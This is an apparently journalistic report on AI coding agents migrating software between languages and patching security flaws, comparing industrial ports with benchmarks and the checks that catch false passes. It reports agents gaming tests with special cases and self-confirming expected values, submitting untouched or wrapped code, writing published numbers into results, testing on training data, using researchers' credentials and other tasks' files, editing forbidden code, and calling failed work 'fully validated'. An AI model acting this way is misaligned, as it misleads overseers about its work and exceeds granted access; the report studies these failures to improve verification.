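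For a project of this size, 19 known regressions is still a good result, and few teams could expect to match it without Bun's advantages. Gergely Orosz's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* lists three conditions for repeating it: a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely robust test suite, and willingness to spend a lot without knowing how well it will work.

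### When there is no test suite to inherit

Mike Krieger, who co-leads a product group at Anthropic, ported the Python tool to TypeScript without a test suite like Bun's. His team had been waiting about half an hour for the tool to build for each release. The new version has 165,000 lines, and the build step that took eight minutes per platform now takes about two seconds.

Krieger redesigned the program, so nobody could compare old and new files line by line. He checked the new version with a small script that ran seven realistic scenarios on both versions and listed every difference in the results. He treated any change in behaviour as a bug. Each failing scenario went to its own agent, and this repeated until all seven passed. A final check compared the output of every command with that of the Python original.

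He also ran the whole migration three times. After each of the first two attempts, he improved the rules and the procedure and threw the code away. Starting over would have been absurd when a port took years, but the successful port took a weekend.

Seven scenarios can cover only a small part of what 165,000 lines of code do, so Claude designed a larger set of tests, ran them on four consecutive nights and fixed what failed. Anthropic says these tests caught small annoyances that no list of scenarios would have predicted. The expected answers come from running the old Python version, which makes it less likely that the new code and its tests share a mistake, although the agent still chooses what to test. Anthropic does not report how many regressions users found afterwards, so the number can't be compared with Bun's 19.

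Requests from real users can also serve as test inputs. Atlassian, which makes the project-tracking software Jira, moved more than 100 pieces of data-fetching code from an old service to a new platform. An agent first compared the new code's responses with those of the live service. The old service then forwarded real requests to the new platform, and the team compared the two sets of responses before switching customers over.

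Real requests include combinations that no test author would think of, but they may leave out rare ones, such as a report that customers run once a year. Repeating real requests as a test suits those that only read data, since repeating a payment could charge somebody twice. Engineers corrected an AI-written description of each piece of code before any agent implemented it. Atlassian says five developers did about two quarters' work in a week, but its account, which also promotes Jira, gives no error count.

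### Comparing old and new in other ways

Google has used agents to move some of its largest machine-learning models from TensorFlow to JAX, two frameworks for building such models. A model consists of layers that perform calculations on the numbers they receive. *Pioneering AI-assisted code migration* (Rogers and Ranganathan, 2026) describes a check that searches for the input on which an old layer and its replacement differ most. The check measures the difference between their outputs, changes the input to increase that difference, and repeats.

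This is a much tougher test than trying inputs at random. Rogers and Ranganathan say that it mathematically verifies that the layers are equivalent, but that is probably too strong, because such a search can settle on one large difference and miss a larger one elsewhere. Correct layers could also be connected wrongly, or some logic could be missing. Google has a second AI score the new code against a checklist to check that it includes all the important logic.

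People write the instructions and examples that guide the agents, and experts review the finished code. On complex YouTube models, the process was 6.4 to 8 times as fast as migrating by hand. Earlier attempts with a single agent overwrote important files and skipped necessary functions. Google does not say how many faults its reviewers now find, or how many get past them.

Apache SkyWalking, an open-source system for monitoring other software, uses short formulas to process the data it collects. In a five-week project that changed about 77,000 lines, a maintainer replaced the engines that run these formulas. According to Apache SkyWalking's *Agentic Vibe Coding in a Mature OSS Project*, the tests ran more than 1,290 formulas through both the old and new engines and required identical results. Other tests started the entire server with real databases.

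The maintainer first decided what could change. Agents could rebuild the internals but had to keep the names of measurements and settings exactly the same, because users' dashboards and alerts depend on them. The maintainer also had to watch Claude work, because it tended to improvise and carry on when it met an obstacle that conflicted with the plan. The maintainer often had to stop it, correct the plan and start again.

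Claude sometimes passed tests that checked only inputs and outputs by adding a special case instead of solving the general problem. It also wrote tests whose expected values matched its own wrong results, and OpenAI's Codex, which the maintainer used as a reviewer, caught several of these. This can't happen when the old engine supplies the expected values. But code that produces identical results can still be hard to extend, so the maintainer reviewed how the new code worked as well as what it produced. It is unclear from the account whether any faults reached users.

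### When the old program cannot settle the question

Spotify was replacing two heavily used sets of user data, and about 1,800 data pipelines (programs that regularly collect and process data) read directly from them. Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* describes how the company's agent, Honk, rewrote pipelines to use the new versions.

The old pipelines showed which fields they used, but not which new field should replace each one. Honk's first instructions came from a guide for human engineers, and it often guessed the replacements wrong. The results improved once the team gave it tables that matched every old field to a new one. Where the right choice depended on how a team used the data, Honk left the field alone and added a comment that linked to the guide.

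The pipelines also rarely had tests that could run during a build, so Honk couldn't check its own work, and the teams that owned the pipelines had to test each change by hand before merging it. Spotify gave up on Honk for one of its three pipeline frameworks because teams used that framework in such different ways that no single set of instructions would cover them. The company still rolled out 240 automated pull requests and estimates that it saved ten weeks of engineering work. It does not say how much time the manual testing took or how many changes the teams had to correct.

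An old program is also much less useful as a check if nobody compares the new one with it until the end. In *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents*, Alves, Politowski and Montandon had Claude Code move 12 features of a 20-year-old shopping mall management system from Visual Basic 6 to C#. The agent could read all the relevant old code and compile its own, but it had only one session per feature and no human feedback. Before the sessions, the engineer who maintains the system had listed 331 business rules and database operations that the new version should reproduce.

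The agent reproduced 70% of them, ranging from 92% in the simplest features to 47% in the two most complex. In 94 of the 100 failures, the agent had left something out, and in the other six it had done something wrong. For example, the old system held some purchase requests until the right people approved them, but the new version created the requests without the approval step.

A compiler can't detect a missing approval step, because the remaining code is still valid. A reviewer who sees only the new code may miss it too. Bun's agents translated the program file by file, and the new code then had to pass tests of what the old program did, so there were two chances to catch an omission. In the shopping-mall system, the omissions were found because an engineer had gone through nearly 36,000 lines of old code by hand and written down what each feature was supposed to do.

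## How often do agents finish a migration when the checking is strict?

Companies rarely write about migrations they abandoned, so Bun and the other ports can't show how often agents succeed. Benchmarks give a better idea, because researchers choose the tasks in advance and report every attempt. *SWE Refactor Bench* (Hong, Chi and colleagues, 2026) had agents migrate 20 open-source programs and accepted 28 of 520 attempts. *XStack* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) had agents move machine-learning projects to different hardware, and the best agent succeeded on 15 of 20.

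### Why an untouched program passes every test

When an agent fixes a bug, a test can show that something changed, because it fails on the old code and passes on the new code. A migration has no such test, because the new program has to do the same things as the old one. The expected results come from the old program, so an agent that returns it unchanged passes every test, no matter how many are added.

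Agents also have less obvious ways to avoid the work. An agent asked to rewrite a C library in Rust could copy the C code into a new file and change only the file's suffix, or write a thin layer of Rust that passes every request to the old C code. Either version would behave correctly, but the company would still have to maintain all its C code.

An engineer who reads the new code would notice this quickly, but an unsupervised migration needs a separate check. *CodeMeepo* (2026) describes a system of agents that migrates whole projects without human help. Each piece counts as finished when it passes a fixed set of tests that the agents can't write or alter. Passing doesn't show that the agents translated everything, so an AI judge that can't edit code compares the parts of the old and new programs and reports anything missing or left as a placeholder.

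### An audit, fixed checks and a search for differences

The programs in Hong and colleagues' benchmark range from a file-upload server with 803 lines to the database SQLite, with 358,006. Seven tasks change the programming language, seven change the application framework, three change the platform (the kind of system or processor the program runs on), and three change the build tools.

Each agent received the original program, written instructions and the tools for both the old and the new technology. It had 6 to 30 hours, depending on the task, and no internet access. The researchers tested eight models, several at more than one effort setting. Each of the 26 combinations of model and effort setting tried each task once.

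A submission had to get through three stages:

- **Audit.** An AI model reads the old and new code and answers between five and ten questions, such as whether the build still compiles any C. It has to cite evidence for every failure. It answers each question three times, the majority answer counts, and a single failed question means a score of zero.
- **Fixed checks.** The researchers ran the original programs and recorded 130,118 results. The new programs have to reproduce all of them. The agents never see these checks, and one wrong result means a score of zero.
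- **Search for differences.** Six other agents each get both versions and one hour to find something the original does that the new version doesn't. Five have an assigned area and one can look anywhere.

The searching agents can reject a submission only by supplying a test that passes on the original and fails three times in a row on the new version. Describing a problem isn't enough, so good work isn't rejected because of an agent's mistaken suspicion.

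The audit is less certain because it depends on a model's judgement. To test it, two software researchers who had no other part in the project judged 156 submissions without seeing the model's verdicts. They agreed with the model on 140. The model was stricter in 14 of the 16 disagreements, but 12 of those 14 submissions also failed the fixed checks. The audit therefore seems to have wrongly rejected few, if any, successful migrations in this sample.

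### Where the attempts failed

According to the audit, 340 of the 520 attempts replaced the old technology. Of those, 252 failed at least one fixed check, which left 88. The searching agents found a difference in 60 of the 88, so 28 attempts (5.4%) passed all three stages.

Another 30 attempts passed every fixed check but failed the audit. If the more than 130,000 fixed checks had been the only requirement, 118 attempts would have counted as successes, and 90 of them, about three quarters, would have been false passes.

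The 5.4% average combines strong and weak agents. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 produced 16 of the 28 successes, and at its best setting it completed 5 of the 20 tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completed at most 4. More than half of the 26 combinations completed none.

The results also depended on the type of migration:

| Type of migration | Attempts | Passed the audit | Also passed every fixed check | Accepted | Average score out of 100 |
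|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build tools | 78 | 63 | 34 | 6 | 31.4 |
| Platform | 78 | 45 | 17 | 4 | 17.2 |
| Framework | 182 | 132 | 25 | 14 | 12.0 |
| Language | 182 | 100 | 12 | 4 | 5.6 |
| All | 520 | 340 | 88 | 28 | 13.4 |

A program often behaves the same after a change of build tools, because most of its own code is unchanged. Moving it to another language replaces all of that code, and only 12 of 182 attempts reached the search for differences.

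Agents completed the same share of build-tool and framework migrations, exactly one attempt in 13, but build-tool migrations scored much higher because of partial credit. A submission that passes the audit and every fixed check gets 40 points, plus 10 for each searching agent that finds no difference. Many build-tool migrations earned some of these points, although the searching agents eventually found a difference in 28 of the 34 they examined.

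Many failed migrations were nearly right. Of the 340 attempts that passed the audit, 58% passed at least 99% of the fixed checks, but only 26% passed all of them. Eighteen failed exactly one check.

One task was to move a web application called Conduit from the Vue framework to React. Four models produced versions that passed 21,768 of 21,769 checks. The original's page addresses contained a "#", which the new versions left out, so every bookmark and shared link to the old site would have stopped working. In another task, five models changed the build tools of PyCryptodome, an encryption library, and passed 380 of 381 checks. Their versions lost the package's description, so its public download page would have been blank.

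Hong and colleagues argue that both checks matter because both faults would cause trouble for real users. That is a fair reason to reject a version that is supposed to replace the original without anyone noticing. But a blank description takes minutes to fix, and the scoring treats it the same as a program that barely runs. The 5.4% figure measures how often agents delivered a finished migration, but it is weak evidence of how much work they saved.

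### Faults that no fixed check covered

Another task was to move cmark, a program that converts simple formatted text into web pages, from C to Rust. As with Bun, the main reason for such a move is to avoid memory errors. In five attempts, the Rust version passed all 4,184 fixed checks but translated the C code statement by statement. It still managed memory by hand, so switching to Rust had not provided the intended safety. These versions passed seven of the audit's eight questions and failed the one about whether the Rust was a real implementation.

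Whether this counts as failure depends on what happens next. Sumner deliberately kept Bun's Rust version close to the Zig original and planned to make it more like ordinary Rust after the release. However, Bun's agents had worked out how long data had to stay in memory, which is probably the hardest part of the job, and the cmark versions skipped that step.

The searching agents found some differences that few people would think to test for. ChartMuseum, a server that stores software packages, accepts uploads in two formats and reads a line in each request's header to tell them apart. The old version ignored everything after the first space or semicolon in that line, but a migrated version ignored only what followed a semicolon, so an extra space could send the request to the wrong part of the program. The test's author hadn't known about the framework detail that caused the old behaviour.

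Another task was to move a program that reads YAML, a format for settings files, from Go to Zig. The original recognised a time even if it had a comma before the fraction of a second, but a migrated version treated such a time as ordinary text.

When an agent searching for differences found one, the search took a median of 17 minutes. A company could run the same kind of search on its own migration at little cost compared with the migration itself.

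How much the search finds depends on the model. The two searching agents that ran on Claude Opus 5 each found a difference in more than half of the 88 submissions, while the other four each did so in 22% to 26%. Without the two Opus agents, 46 submissions would have survived instead of 28. A stronger model would quite likely find differences in some of the 28 as well, so surviving the search doesn't prove that two programs are equivalent.

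### Moving machine-learning projects to different hardware

Most published machine-learning code uses the PyTorch framework and runs on Nvidia's graphics chips (GPUs). Google makes a different kind of chip, the TPU, which people usually program with the JAX framework. In Cai and colleagues' benchmark, an agent receives a PyTorch project and a TPU machine with no machine-learning software on it. The agent has to install the software it needs, rewrite the project in JAX and train the project's model at full scale. The new code can't use PyTorch, which prevents an agent from passing by handing back the original.

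The target is usually a result that the project's authors published, such as the model's accuracy on a standard test. Training involves some randomness, so the new version only has to come close. The agent isn't told which experiment the researchers will grade or what number it has to reach. The researchers run the submitted code on a freshly wiped machine and compare the result with the target.

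Choosing a fair target took some care. The makemore project reports an error score of about 1.92 (lower is better), but its original code averaged 1.989 when the researchers ran it eight times. The original code would have missed a target of 1.92, so they set the limit at 2.023. They considered more than 200 projects and rejected most because of problems with the published number.

To pass, an agent must reach the target and produce a trained model that loads into the original PyTorch program. One AI judge also checks that the result came from the right experiment, and another looks for cheating. If an agent fails, the researchers tell it which experiment they are grading and let it try again, but it may change only the script that starts the experiment.

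Seven agents each tried all 20 projects. Of the 140 attempts, 30 passed at first and 44 (31%) had passed after a second chance. Counting second chances, Claude Opus 5 passed 15 projects, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 9 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash passed 8. None of the others passed more than 5.

Across both rounds, 102 results reached the target, but the judges rejected 56 of them, so checking only the final number would have been badly misleading. In 21 cases, the agent had used its second chance to rebuild code it was supposed to leave alone. Some of the rebuilt versions may have worked, but they broke the rules of the test.

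Other rejected results were false. One agent wrote the published number into its results next to its own, and another tested its model on its training data. Some agents used files or machines that belonged to other tasks. In early experiments, agents that got stuck used the researchers' credentials, so the researchers tightened security and repeated the three affected attempts. DeepSeek's agent reached the target on 15 projects, but the judges rejected about half of those results, mostly for cheating.

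Honest agents also handed in work they had not checked properly. GPT-5.6 Sol estimated that a full training run would take a few hours, and submitted its code without running it. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 ran a full experiment, got a score far below the published one and still called its migration "fully validated". Claude Opus 5 usually ran the original experiment to the end and compared the numbers before submitting. This checking was expensive, at an average of $92 per project against $1.90 for DeepSeek's agent, but it probably explains much of Opus's lead.

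In an earlier experiment, GPT-5.5 translated 12 small projects from PyTorch to JAX on the same GPU and passed 116 of 117 checks. Cai and colleagues conclude that the difficulty comes from the change of hardware. That may be largely right, but only five of the 12 projects appear in the main benchmark, and the checks differed. For instance, the earlier agents didn't have to reproduce a published result on a machine they had set up themselves.

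At the same effort setting, Claude Opus 5 passed 75% of the tasks in this benchmark and 20% of those in Hong and colleagues'. One reason is that the machine-learning benchmark checks less of each project. It grades a single main experiment, and the successful versions of two large libraries kept only the parts that experiment needed. Someone who relied on the other features would not consider those libraries migrated. The second chance also helped, since Opus passed only 60% on its first try.

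### Why did the industrial ports do better?

Program size does not explain the difference. Bun had more than 13 times as much code as the largest program in Hong and colleagues' language tasks. Agents also fail on much smaller jobs. *SWE-Bench ProMax* tests refactoring, or reorganising code without changing what it does. The average task involves about 262 lines in 11 files, and the best model completed only 41.2% of the tasks.

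The conditions were very different, however:

| | Hong and colleagues | Cai and colleagues | Bun port |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the project | Researchers | Researchers | Bun's creator |
| Human guidance | Written instructions | Written instructions, then one message after a failure | An engineer supervised for most of 11 days |
| Could agents see which tests failed? | No | No | Yes |
| Attempts | One | One, plus a limited second chance | Repeated fixes until every test passed |
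| Cost of using the model | $2 to $144 per task on average | $0.50 to $92 per project on average | About $165,000 |
| Standard for success | Audit, every fixed check and six searching agents | Target result, two judges and a loading test | Every existing test, with later fixes allowed |

The biggest advantage Bun's agents had was probably access to the failing tests, which they could work through one at a time. Benchmark agents could compare their work with the original program, but they had to decide what to compare. In Hong and colleagues' study, 140 attempts passed at least 99% of the fixed checks but not all of them, failing a median of 12.5 checks. Given a list of those failures, the agents could probably have fixed many of them, although the researchers did not test this.

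Companies also give their agents much more human help. Sumner could correct Bun's agents when they used empty stand-ins, but a benchmark agent that takes the same shortcut scores zero.

Bun's port cost far more per line than the benchmark tasks did. It cost about 31 cents for every line of old code. In Hong and colleagues' benchmark, Claude Opus 5 cost an average of $75 per task at its best setting, and the programs in the language tasks averaged about 17,000 lines. Even if those tasks cost ten times the average, they would cost less than 5 cents a line. In the machine-learning benchmark, agents that cost ten times as much passed about 25 percentage points more of the projects. But that trend is based on only seven agents, and the expensive ones also run on stronger models.

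Running the same agents again would probably do little for the 13 tasks in Hong and colleagues' benchmark that none of them completed. Each of the 20 tasks had 26 separate attempts. If every attempt had had the same 5.4% chance, about 15 tasks would have had at least one success. Only 7 did, and two of the easier tasks account for 15 of the 28 successes. Starting over worked for Krieger, but he improved the rules each time.

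Part of the gap comes from how success is defined. Six agents with an hour each could easily have found one of the regressions that Bun's tests missed, and the benchmark would then have rejected the port. Bun's team could fix such faults and still release the program.

Published accounts are also a selected sample, because companies tend to choose projects with good tests and committed engineers, and to publish the ones that work. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) describes another success, a port that produced 800,000 lines of Rust and would have cost too much before agents. A handful of such accounts shows what is possible under good conditions, but we can't calculate a success rate from them.

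Neither benchmark tested Claude Fable 5, which Sumner used in a pre-release version. Some of Bun's advantage may therefore have come from the model, and the benchmark results may already understate what the best agents can do, but neither benchmark shows how large either effect is.

Anthropic's move of a live service from Python to Rust suggests how companies can check a migration by searching for differences between the old and new versions. The service handles requests to Claude from customers and from Anthropic's own apps, and its traffic had grown about 1,800-fold since early 2024. Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026) explains that users of such systems often rely on quirks that the test suite doesn't cover. Claude wrote a first version of the core code in about a week, but the team then had to establish that it behaved like the old code. They used the existing service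 as the standard, and teams of agents found and fixed the differences.

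## What shows that a security patch has fixed the flaw?

When Anthropic moved its live service to Rust, the old version showed what the new one should do. An unpatched program is a less reliable guide for a security patch, because its behaviour includes the flaw. The patch has to stop an attack without changing anything else, so tests should check that attacks fail and legitimate uses still work.

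Researchers and companies use six main checks. One runs a proof-of-concept input, which triggers a vulnerability and so shows that it exists. Another runs a developer's test, which the project's maintainers wrote to accompany their fix.

| Check | What a pass shows | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The scanner finding disappears | The code no longer matches the scanner's pattern | The flaw may remain in a form the scanner doesn't recognise |
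| The proof-of-concept input no longer works | One known attack fails | Other inputs may reach the same flaw |
| Existing tests pass | Behaviour that the tests cover hasn't changed | The tests may not cover the code around the flaw |
| Variant attacks fail | A search found no other attack that works | The search may have missed one, or the patch may have broken something |
| Valid inputs behave as before | The program gives the expected results on a sample of harmless inputs | Inputs outside the sample may behave differently |
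| The developer's test passes | The patch does what the maintainers wanted in the cases they tested | The maintainers may have overlooked some cases |

### Fixes at the place of the warning

Many scanner findings are routine because the code that triggers the warning is also the code at fault. For example, some XML parsers let a malicious file read other files on the computer, and the usual fix is to switch to a safer parser. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) gave three AI models scanner warnings while the models wrote Python programs. The warnings helped most when the model could fix the problem with a local change to the code, as with the parser.

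*CodeCureAgent* (2025) describes a sensible way to check fixes for code warnings. An agent first decides whether the warning is real. The system then accepts a fix only if the project builds, the warning goes away, no new warning appears and the existing tests pass.

Upgrading an outside component is similar. A scanner compares the component's version with a list of known flaws, and the agent moves the project to a version that fixes them. The maintainers have already written the patch, so the main risk is that the agent breaks the project, which a build and a good test suite will often catch. However, the company is then relying on the maintainers to have fixed the flaw completely.

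A cleared scanner warning is weak evidence of security on its own. Lunghi and colleagues compared models with and without scanner guidance in 12 cases on one set of tasks. In all 12, guidance significantly increased the share of working programs with no warnings, but an AI judge that the researchers had validated against human judgements confirmed a significant security gain in only two. On another set of tasks, the scanners flagged at most 5.6% of the programs that worked but were insecure.

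Agents can also follow a warning too closely. A third set of tasks required a server to accept connections from other machines, which one scanner rule treats as a risk. The models removed the required setting in 79 of 83 cases, although their instructions gave the task priority over the warning. This cleared the warning but made the program useless, because other machines could no longer reach the server. Two of the three models date from 2024, so current agents may well handle such conflicts better.

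### One attack, tried before and after

A proof-of-concept input is better evidence than a warning because it shows that an attacker can reach the flaw. In *The History Is the Detector* (2026), an agent runs the attack on the original program, on the patched program, and again after removing the patch. The attack has to work, fail and then work again, so a problem with the test machine is unlikely to be the only reason it failed. All 23 patches in the experiment passed, but the paper relied on the agent's own record of the results and does not treat them as a measure of general correctness.

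An attack on a patched program can fail simply because the program no longer builds. *P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts an attack as blocked only if the program ran and the harmful effect did not occur. It counts timeouts and failed builds as inconclusive. Some flaws show up only on some runs, so Le, Shi and Xing ran each attack ten times for *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026).

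The project's existing tests may catch a patch that stops the attack by breaking a feature, but they often don't cover the code near the flaw. Le and colleagues tested three generations of Anthropic's models, whose patches stopped 78% to 90% of the attacks. The existing tests passed in 95% to 97% of cases for all three, so they did little to distinguish good patches from bad ones.

### A crash far from its cause

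When a C or C++ program crashes, the crash report lists the functions that were running at that moment. But the mistake may have happened much earlier, in a function that had already finished, so an agent that reads only the report can put its fix in the wrong place.

*PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language. Its compiler turns a Ruby program into simpler instructions, and its virtual machine carries them out. When a program passes 14 or fewer values to a function, the compiler puts each value in its own slot. If there are 15 or more, it packs them into a list in a single slot. The virtual machine determines from the number of values which arrangement the compiler used.

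The flaw, CVE-2022-1276, involves an assignment that adds two values to the ones the programmer wrote. The compiler should therefore start packing the values into a list when the programmer has written 13, but one line used 14 as the limit. With exactly 13, the compiler left all 15 values unpacked. Because the count was 15, the virtual machine treated an ordinary value as the address of a list and read memory it should not have.

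The developers corrected the limit in the compiler. An agent instead made the virtual machine check, at the point of the crash, that the value was a list. The known attack stopped working, but the compiler still produced the wrong instructions. The agent had protected only assignments to part of a string, so a similar assignment to part of an array still read the wrong memory.

The patch could also turn a crash into a wrong answer. If the first of the 15 values was a list, it passed the new check, and the virtual machine treated its contents as the full set of values. Re-running attacks and watching for crashes would not have exposed this mistake, because nothing crashed.

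### Attacking the patch

One way to find an incomplete patch is to attack the patched program again. In the system that Iranmanesh and colleagues built, one agent writes a working attack and another patches the program to block it. The attacking agent then looks for a different way to exploit the same flaw. If it succeeds, the patching agent must block that attack too, and the exchange can continue for up to four rounds. The attacking agent can't weaken the program, and the patching agent can't edit or delete the attacks.

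The test covered 101 known vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Java projects. In 41 runs, the attacker got past a patch that had blocked the original attack. The system didn't automatically check that each new attack was different, so some may be variations on the same idea, but they still worked on the patched program. The rate ranged from 31% to 47% across four models, so the result wasn't limited to one model.

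The researchers then tested the final patches with handwritten attacks that they had kept from the agents. On average, the patches blocked 84.7% of the attacks that the official fix blocks, compared with 78.1% when an agent patched the program once without seeing an attack. The average cost per vulnerability rose from $0.45 to $2.09, which is very little compared with the cost of an engineer's time.

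Official fixes can be incomplete too. The Java library plexus-utils unpacks archives, and a malicious archive could use a file name such as "../escape.txt" to write outside the chosen folder. In 2016, the maintainers added a check that the full path of each file began with the path of the folder. But if the folder was "/tmp/x/target", a file in "/tmp/x/target_EVIL" also passed, because its path begins with the same characters. The maintainers fixed this in 2025 by requiring a separator after the folder's name.

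Companies that upgraded after 2016 still had part of the flaw for about nine years, although they had done what a scanner would normally recommend. Iranmanesh and colleagues found attacks that still worked after the official fix for 40 of the 101 vulnerabilities. *SoK: Towards Effective Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2025) cites a much lower estimate, that about 12% of security patches are defective (7% don't fully fix the flaw and 5% introduce a new one). The figures probably differ mainly because Iranmanesh and colleagues were looking for gaps. By either figure, an agent's patches don't have to be perfect to match those that people write.

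### When valid calls stop working

Variant attacks can't reveal a patch that blocks too much. Le and colleagues at Northwestern University illustrate this with PHP's range() function, which lists the values from one endpoint to another, so range(1, 4) gives 1, 2, 3 and 4.

PHP gives each type of value an internal number: 5 for a decimal number, 6 for a string (a piece of text) and 7 for an array (a list). To decide whether both endpoints were strings, range() added their type numbers and checked whether the total was at least 12. Two strings make 12, but so do a decimal number and an array. The call range(9.9, []) therefore made PHP treat both values as strings, and PHP crashed.

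PHP's maintainers replaced the sum with a direct check of the types. A more defensive patch would keep the sum and, just before the point where PHP crashes, report an error unless both endpoints are strings. Both patches stop the crash and pass PHP's older tests.

However, PHP allows calls such as range(9.9, '0'), for which it should convert the text '0' to a number and count down from 9.9. The maintainers' patch does this, but the defensive patch rejects the call with an error. Only the test that the maintainers added distinguishes the two patches, because it requires the exact list of numbers.

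### How many wrong patches does a single attack input let through?

Shen and colleagues' benchmark, released in September 2026, has 213 tasks from 32 C and C++ projects. Each of 11 agents received the project's code, the crash report, one attack input and the commands to build and run the program. The researchers turned off web access and limited spending to $5 per task, or $20 for one system that runs four groups of agents at once.

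The researchers created more inputs by fuzzing, which runs a program on large numbers of altered inputs. Some inputs crashed the flawed program but not a version with a reference patch that the researchers had reviewed by hand. These became extra attacks, and a typical task had dozens of them. On inputs that were harmless in both versions, an agent's patched program had to give the same output as the reference version without causing new memory errors. It also had to pass every project test that the reference version passed.

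| Agent | Stopped the original attack | Stopped all the attacks | Passed the behaviour checks | Passed everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 70.9% | 59.2% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 81.2% | 70.0% | 58.2% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 68.1% | 56.8% |
| Average of all 11 agents | 83.1% | 65.9% | 63.4% | 45.3% |

These results give a rough estimate of *f*, the chance that a check passes a wrong result. Codex failed at least one check on 40.8% of the tasks. Testing only with the original attack input would have passed 93% of its wrong patches (38 of the 40.8 percentage points) and about 95% of those from the other two leading agents. Knowing that a Codex patch stopped the original attack therefore raises the chance that it is right only from 59% to 61%.

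The estimate for all 11 agents together is 69%. This is probably too low, because it counts tasks where an agent produced no patch as wrong patches that the check rejected.

Between 44% and 55% of the top three agents' wrong patches would have passed if the only test had been to run all the attacks. With the behaviour checks alone, 26% to 29% would have passed. These checks use harmless inputs, but they catch more bad patches than the attacks do because a fix in the wrong place often changes what the program produces. For example, Claude Code's patch for the 3D-model library assimp stopped an overflow but altered the number of faces in the model.

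Of the 81 wrong Codex patches that stopped the original attack, 41 only added a check or a similar safeguard near the crash. Other agents failed in cruder ways, such as when Buttercup, a system built for a security contest, stopped an overflow in the network tool nDPI by deleting the whole block of code that extracted details of encrypted connections.

There were 67 tasks that no agent solved. Raising the spending limit from $5 to $15 increased Codex's success rate only from 59.2% to 61.5%, and raising it further didn't help. A manual review found that about 7% of the Codex patches that passed all the strict checks still left part of the cause unfixed.

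The estimate of over nine in ten applies to difficult flaws. Shen and colleagues chose vulnerabilities whose correct fix lay outside the functions in the crash report, so that a simple check at the place of the crash would usually be wrong. Only 92 of 300 tasks in an older benchmark they also examined met this condition. When a flaw's cause is at the place of the crash, stopping one attack is much better evidence that the patch has fixed it.

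Other studies still find many false passes. *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (2026) reviews a US government contest in which AI systems found and repaired flaws that experts had planted in real software. A manual review found faults in 20 of 53 Claude Code patches (38%) that had passed every automatic check. For two strong contest systems, the share was 16% to 21%.

Agents have improved a great deal since April 2025, when Meta tested several models with a simple patching tool. The models' patches stopped the crash in about 60% of tasks, but in only 5% to 11% of tasks did the patch also survive more fuzzing and a comparison with the official fix. The more recent success rate near 60% comes from a different benchmark, so it isn't directly comparable with the 5% to 11%, but the flaws in that benchmark were chosen to be hard.

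Meta's results also show why a fairly good check may not be enough when an agent is usually wrong. Security experts reviewed 44 patches that had survived fuzzing and rejected 39. Comparison with the official fix caught 32 of those 39, so *f* was only 18%. But because only five of the 44 patches were right, seven of the 12 that passed the comparison were wrong.

### Ninety per cent of crashes, sixty-one per cent of developer's tests

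An October 2026 study by Le and colleagues used 112 past security bugs from 84 projects written in C, C++, Go and Rust. It wasn't limited to bugs with distant causes, and it used the tests that maintainers had added with their own fixes.

| Model | Stopped the attack | Passed the developer's test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 60.7% |

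Opus 4.7 wrote patches that stopped 101 of the attacks, but 33 of those patches failed the developer's test. Le and colleagues conclude that scores based only on stopping attacks make the problem look nearly solved. They are right, but the share of attack-stopping patches that failed the developer's test also fell, from 44% for the oldest model to 33% for the newest.

Scores also depended on whether the agent knew how to build and test the project. In one experiment, Sonnet 4.0 stopped 92% of the attacks on C and C++ projects when it was given instructions for this, and 72% when it had to work out the steps itself. The instructions made little difference for Go and Rust, where most projects use the same standard commands. The share of C and C++ patches that passed the developer's test rose only from 28% to 36%, which is two more bugs out of 25.

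This makes benchmark scores hard to compare unless researchers publish their instructions. A company can simply write the instructions down so that its agent can build the program, which it must do to test its own patch.

The form in which the agent saw the attack also mattered. When it saw a short Go program that triggered the flaw, it stopped 95% of the attacks on Go projects, compared with 69% when it had only a description. In C and C++ projects, seeing the attack as a file of raw data made no difference, probably because the file doesn't show which function the attack uses or what should have happened. The pass rate on the developer's tests again rose less than the share of attacks stopped, from 42% to 48% for Go.

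### Leaked answers and memorised patches

Researchers usually test agents on old vulnerabilities because these have known fixes. But an agent may find the fix instead of working it out, and Le and colleagues saw this happen in three ways:

- With web search on, an agent repairing the Go package xz had fetched the official patch by its fourth action.
- An agent with the full history of bluemonday, which removes dangerous code from web pages, found an earlier fix for a related bug and copied it almost line for line.
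- In an early version of the test setup, an agent working on PHP read a settings file that pointed to the official patch. Its own changes were identical.

If an agent copies the official fix for an old flaw, that shows little about how it would handle a new flaw that nobody has fixed. Searching a project's history is still good engineering, and a human developer would probably do the same. For a company with an old flaw, a copy of the official fix may be the best result. Pogorelec (2026), in *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem*, advises buyers to ask vendors whether the agent had access to the web or the project's history during testing.

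Even with the web turned off and the history deleted, a model may remember a fix from its training. To measure this, Shen and colleagues compared agents' patches with the original developers' patches on the older benchmark, looking at the changes and the surrounding logic but ignoring comments and wording. About 25% of the agents' patches were nearly the same as the originals. When the models saw only the faulty piece of code and couldn't run anything, the figure was 11%.

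A close match doesn't prove that a model remembered the patch, because two programmers may well add the same check on a value's length. Agents that can explore a whole project should also find the right fix more often, which would make their patches look more like the originals. So the 25% is best read as an upper estimate of near-copying from memory.

For their own benchmark, Shen and colleagues moved each flaw into a newer version of its project and rewrote the surrounding code so that the old patch no longer fitted. At most 1.4% of the patches from the three agents they examined then closely matched the developers' patches. The drop is probably partly due to harder tasks, since about 40% of the patches changed a completely different part of the program. But memory can't explain much of the agents' success on this benchmark.

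### Can a good patch fail the developer's test?

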